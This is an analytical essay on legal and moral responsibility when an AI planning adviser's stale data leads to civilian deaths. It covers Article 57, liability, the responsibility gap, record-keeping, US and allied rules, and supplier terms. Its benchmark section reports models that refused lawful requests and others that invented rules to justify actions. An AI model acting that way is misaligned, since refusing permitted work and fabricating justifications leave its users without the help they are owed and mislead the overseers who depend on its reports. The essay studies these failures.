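A tester could have found the weakness by feeding the system out-of-date entries. Comparing its answers with the database would not have been enough, because the database listed the town as evacuated. In their WARBENCH tests, Li and colleagues removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information from scenarios, and separately inserted conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. A tester who omits such checks will rarely face anything worse than a poor appraisal. If a senior official waived the checks to save time,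 that official is more responsible than the tester.

The supplier may have been the only one who knew, from other customers, that its software drops dates. But the state owned the database, trained the staff and bought the system, and it could have known without understanding AI that evacuation records go out of date.

Replacing a large staff with software may also have removed a safeguard, since a civil affairs officer on that staff might have mentioned the email. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another.

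### What the law requires of planners

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

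Because the article uses the word "plan", it applies to staff officers as well as commanders. Switzerland originally accepted these duties only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but dropped that restriction in 2005. An AI adviser has no duties under the article, so its users cannot pass their duties on to it.

The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, which covers the shelling but not the drive through the town. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and this broader duty covers the choice of route. A contingency plan harms nobody until it is used, but the officers who later carry it out will have to verify its facts again.

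The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though its law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions. Britain ratified it with a statement that commanders and planners have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An AI adviser may make this standard stricter. If a headquarters has a tool that can search every inbox in seconds, its lawyers will find it hard to argue that the aid organisation's email was not reasonably available.

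Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated much of northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him. A commander misled by an AI adviser could use the same defence if he had good reason to trust the adviser.

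A breach of Article 57 is not necessarily a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which Britain has joined and the United States has not, requires that a commander knew his attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and our commander believed the town was empty. In 2015, an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, because it found that the crew had not known the building was a hospital.

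The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, though not mere negligence, could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. Suppose the supplier had told the headquarters that its software omitted dates from one entry in twenty, and the chief of staff had kept using it for evacuation records. A prosecutor could then argue that he had knowingly risked people's lives. A published error rate therefore makes it easier to prosecute staff who ignore it, as well as helping those who are careful.

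The doctrine of command responsibility fits this case badly. It makes commanders criminally liable when they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. Software cannot commit a crime, and probably nobody in the corps did either, so the doctrine probably doesn't make the commander liable. He is still answerable for his own decision and for how he ran his headquarters.

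### Who pays

A state is responsible for violations of the protocol by its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, even if no one person is proved to have had a guilty mind. But if everyone took all feasible precautions and the civilians died anyway, there may have been no violation, and the state may owe nothing.

States sometimes pay without settling that question. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases used to protect embassies listed the Chinese embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had voiced doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. The United States called the bombing an accident and paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and later $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded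 six others.

Families will struggle to win damages from the supplier in American courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives sued the government and the companies behind the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because the deaths had resulted from combat. A separate Supreme Court ruling from 1988 gives military contractors a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor didn't hide a danger it knew about. The maker of a commercial language model may not qualify for that defence, because the government never specified how the model should work, but the 1992 ruling might still protect the company.

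The law of war does little for the 40 soldiers, because it does not protect troops from their own side's bad plans. A 1950 US Supreme Court decision stops American service members, and in most cases their families, from suing the government over deaths in service. British families have a better chance, since the UK Supreme Court in 2013 let relatives of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims over equipment and training. It did so because officials may have made the relevant decisions far from the fighting. A decision to buy planning software without testing it on old data might also count as one made far from the fighting.

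The supplier is therefore the party least likely to pay, although it may know the most about the software's faults. A headquarters can partly correct this with a contract that requires the supplier to disclose and repair known faults. The Army War College's contract for Donovan, however, included no money for repairs.

### Is anyone to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", and in 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. The argument is that we can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it, but neither the makers nor the users of a learning system can fully predict what it will do. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, so there will be deaths for which no one is to blame, even when a person doing the machine's job would have been to blame.

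Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. A planning adviser leaves the choice to a person, and many soldiers think this closes the responsibility gap. US Army doctrine holds commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. The commander answers for ordering the attack on the information he had, whether it came from a scout, a map or a machine. He could not have predicted a scout's mistake either, yet people don't think that relying on scouts creates a responsibility gap.

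This reply is right that the commander always has a duty to explain the attack and correct what went wrong, whoever advised him. But having that duty is different from being to blame. If a lazy scout reported the town empty without going there, the commander would have to answer for the attack, but most of the blame would be the scout's. When software makes the report, there may be nobody to take the scout's share of the blame, or it may be spread across a tester, a database clerk and a purchasing official, each of whom made a small mistake that would have been harmless on its own.

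The gap is narrow in this example because an investigator could trace the deaths to a stale entry, a missing date and an unread email, all cases of ordinary carelessness. It would be wider if the adviser had misjudged the enemy general for reasons that nobody could reconstruct. But armies seldom punish human intelligence officers for honest misjudgements of the enemy, so there would often have been nobody to blame without AI either.

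A greater danger is that people will blame the machine when they could blame a person. Erskine and Miller warn that users who mistake fluent software for a reasoning agent may treat it as able to bear responsibility, which lets leaders "off the moral hook". A commander who tells an inquiry that the AI made an error is encouraging investigators to stop before they examine his own conduct.

### A signature without a decision

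Decision laundering, Matlin's term for passing off somebody's choice as the result of analysis, can make the commander's responsibility purely formal. Suppose an inquiry examines the attack. The commander shows that his staff recommended the northern route, and the staff officer shows that the wargame supported it. The tester produces a certificate, and the supplier produces a contract under which a human makes every decision. The documents are all genuine, and the commander signed the order. But nobody can say who decided that a faster crossing was worth the risk to a town, because the ranking hid that trade-off.

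The inquiry could ask the commander why he preferred the northern route and what would have changed his mind. If he can only repeat that it won 80% of the games, he accepted responsibility for a decision he didn't really make. Asking him the same questions before the attack would be more useful and would take about ten minutes.

Haste makes this more likely. In *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an army officer and two academics imagine a commander with minutes to respond to a reported invasion. They warn that his judgement could be reduced to "a procedural step". They propose an international system of circuit breakers, like those in stock markets, that would pause offensive operations when a conflict escalates too fast, though they acknowledge that an aggressor might exploit the pause. A corps could adopt a milder version on its own by requiring a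 second officer to agree before a plan made in under two hours goes ahead.

Formal responsibility can also be unfair to the person who holds it. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. If the army sacks the commander for one bad slide and changes nothing else, his successor will be shown similar slides.

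An inquiry can avoid both outcomes by asking who made each earlier choice, and each person should answer for the choice they made. The commander set the two-hour deadline, an official waived the tests, and perhaps the chief of staff reran the game until the north won.

### Records that would help

None of this is possible unless the headquarters keeps records. Investigating the attack would require at least these:

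- The source and date of every fact in the plan. These would have shown the staff officer that the entry was eleven weeks old, perhaps in time.
- The exact model, instructions and settings. Investigators need these to run the system again and see how often it drops a date.
- Every option and every wargame run, including the rejected ones, with the weights behind the ranking. These would expose any laundering.
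- The planners' own estimates and objections, with times. These would show whether anyone doubted the slide.
- The test results and any waiver, with the name of the person who signed it.

The adviser's written explanation of its choice should not rank high on the list, because it may not reflect how the system made that choice.

Armed forces keep poor records even of wargames that don't involve AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) describes the Pentagon's central store of wargame data as a "desert of half-documented exercises". The group, which lobbies for AI regulation, wants Congress to fund a joint centre that would digitise the store and measure whether wargames work. Logging software runs takes almost no effort, so an AI wargame could in principle be better documented than a human one.

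Keeping more records can also make planners less honest, because they may stop writing down their doubts if they know a prosecutor may read them. The US Air Force deals with this by running two inquiries after a serious crash. In one, investigators look for causes and promise some witnesses confidentiality so that they will admit mistakes. The other gathers evidence for courts and the public. A headquarters could investigate failed plans in the same way, though the bereaved may resent being unable to read the franker report.

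### Rules that bind the Pentagon

The best-known American rule on military AI does not cover planning advice. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It binds the department's personnel, but the deputy secretary can waive its reviews for urgent military need. Software that proposes a river crossing is not a weapon, so a command can install it without the senior reviews that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

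More general rules do apply. Officers must obey the law of war whatever software they use. The Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles in 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These cover planning software, but they don't specify what a staff should do before it adopts a machine's plan. In his AI strategy of January 2026, which is also an order, Hegseth directed the department to move faster and reduce barriers.

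Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes the act's AI provisions. Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027, covering performance, testing, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

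A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A planning tool used by forty officers at one headquarters could therefore fall outside the compulsory assessment, even if it shaped the plan for a major war. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. But the section also requires the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of the final use, so the Pentagon could choose to examine small planning tools strictly.

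Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI. Its report, due in January 2027, must include guardrails for human decision-making. The law gives the committee no budget or staff of its own. As of the end of June 2026, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. Section 1061 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, but this requirement, too, concerns weapons.

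Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to review its purchasing rules so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon therefore had to speed up its purchasing months before its common test was due. A command that buys an AI planner in the meantime has to devise its own tests.

### What Congress may add

The next authorisation act could close the gap for planning advice. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences operational decisions about the use of force. The new rules would have to address approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid retesting. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the draft explicitly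 mentions "operational planning", which Clark calls a "big change". The draft would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents.

Such a policy would cover the attack on the town. Auditability might have preserved the entry's date, and an incident report could have warned other headquarters using the same software. But the draft lets the Pentagon decide what counts as human involvement, and the Pentagon could decide that a signature is enough.

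The Senate committee's version is stronger on responsibility but mostly concerns weapons and the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the systems work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so most of this testing might not happen. The text also bars AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

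Vincent (2026) writes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a separate bipartisan bill would require new reports on commercial models the military already uses, but its guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the main authorisation bill on 8 December. Committee proposals often change or disappear in such negotiations, and the text will not bind the Pentagon unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

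### Allies, summits and the United Nations

The most directly applicable rule is Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, which covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including planning software. It requires each part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for its ethical use of AI, and to assess the risks of each system. It binds the ministry's own staff, but a bereaved family can't sue simply because someone ignored it.

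NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, are looser. The allies agreed that their AI should be lawful, traceable, reliable and governable, that they would reduce bias, and that humans should be clearly responsible for it. The principles are a political commitment, with no rule about when planners in a NATO headquarters should consult Maven and no penalty for relying on it too much.

International agreements on military AI only make recommendations. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023. By the end of that year, 51 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI. Erskine and Miller read it as being about weapons, although it refers broadly to "military AI capabilities". The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a blueprint that 61 states supported. It comes closer to addressing planning, because it mentions command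 and control, miscalculation and escalation. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. His report followed in June 2025. Neither document restricts what a planning staff may do.

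States agree most about nuclear weapons. American planning guidance from 2024 promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them, and the Seoul blueprint contains similar wording. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the estimates that reach the president, but the promise requires only that people take part.

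### Limits that suppliers set

Some suppliers used to refuse military work, but they have dropped most of those limits. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI ended its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while keeping a ban on developing or using weapons. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Meta still prohibited military uses of its Llama models in its public terms, but let defence partners build on them under looser terms. Scale AI advertised one result, Defense Llama, for "planning military or intelligence operations".

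Such terms bind a customer only through its contract, and a powerful customer can demand different terms. Hegseth told officials in his strategy to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened the company in February 2026, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation more often given to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments.

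Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the "supply-chain risk" label in September (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have saved the town, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had listed operational planning among the military uses the company supported. Suppliers have negotiated over weapons and surveillance but largely left planning to their customers. A supplier could still usefully attach conditions to planning without refusing any mission, for example by requiring a date beside every retrieved fact.

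### Conditions for each function

The conditions can vary with the adviser's task. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found language models more reliable at spotting the facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values or judging whether force was proportionate. Some models invented rules to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. The paper calls the use of general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls "premature". It proposes a separate program that checks recommendations against doctrine, flags uncertainty and refers doubtful cases to a person.

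*MA-Bench* (2026) tests whether models' operational planning follows doctrine, and gives no credit for fluent prose. It gives commanders a score that weights errors by severity, and some errors are disqualifying on their own. This suits planning, where one wrong entry can matter more than many well-written paragraphs. But a plan can follow doctrine and still rely on a false report that a town is empty, so the data still needs checking even when the score is good.

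In the table below, a name in brackets gives the source that proposed the condition or whose method it was drawn from. The other conditions follow from the failure at the crossing or from ordinary staff practice.

| Function | Testing | Human estimate first | Records | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | Remove facts and add conflicting reports (Li and colleagues) | Staff does its own mission analysis (Wilcox and Metcalf) | Source and date of every fact | None |
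| Checking | Plant errors and count how many the software finds | Already met, because people wrote the plan | Each fault found and what the staff did about it | None |
| Proposing | Weight errors by severity, with vetoes (*MA-Bench*); check against doctrine (*ARMOR 2025*) | Staff sketches its options before prompting (Wilcox and Metcalf) | Enough for an audit (House Armed Services Committee) | Purely generative tools for developing options (Barry and Wilcox) |
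| Simulating the enemy | Auditable safety case (Matlin) | Planners write down what they expect the enemy to do | Enemy's aims and decision logic (Wolfe); every run | Real plans, until a safety case exists (Matlin); games between models as evidence of human judgement (Panda and Reddie) |
| Ranking | Change the weights and see whether the order changes | Commander sets the criteria and weights | Weights, scores and rejected options | Nuclear launch decisions (Arms Control Association) |

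A product that combines several functions should meet the conditions for each of them. Thunderforge's buyers asked for retrieval, proposals and automated wargames in one system, and a good result for its document search would be no reason to trust its simulated enemy. Errors can also carry over from one function to another. At the crossing, the adviser retrieved a stale entry, and its proposal, wargame and ranking were all based on it. A commander who allows only retrieval, because it seems the safest function, still needs to see the dates of the entries it retrieves.
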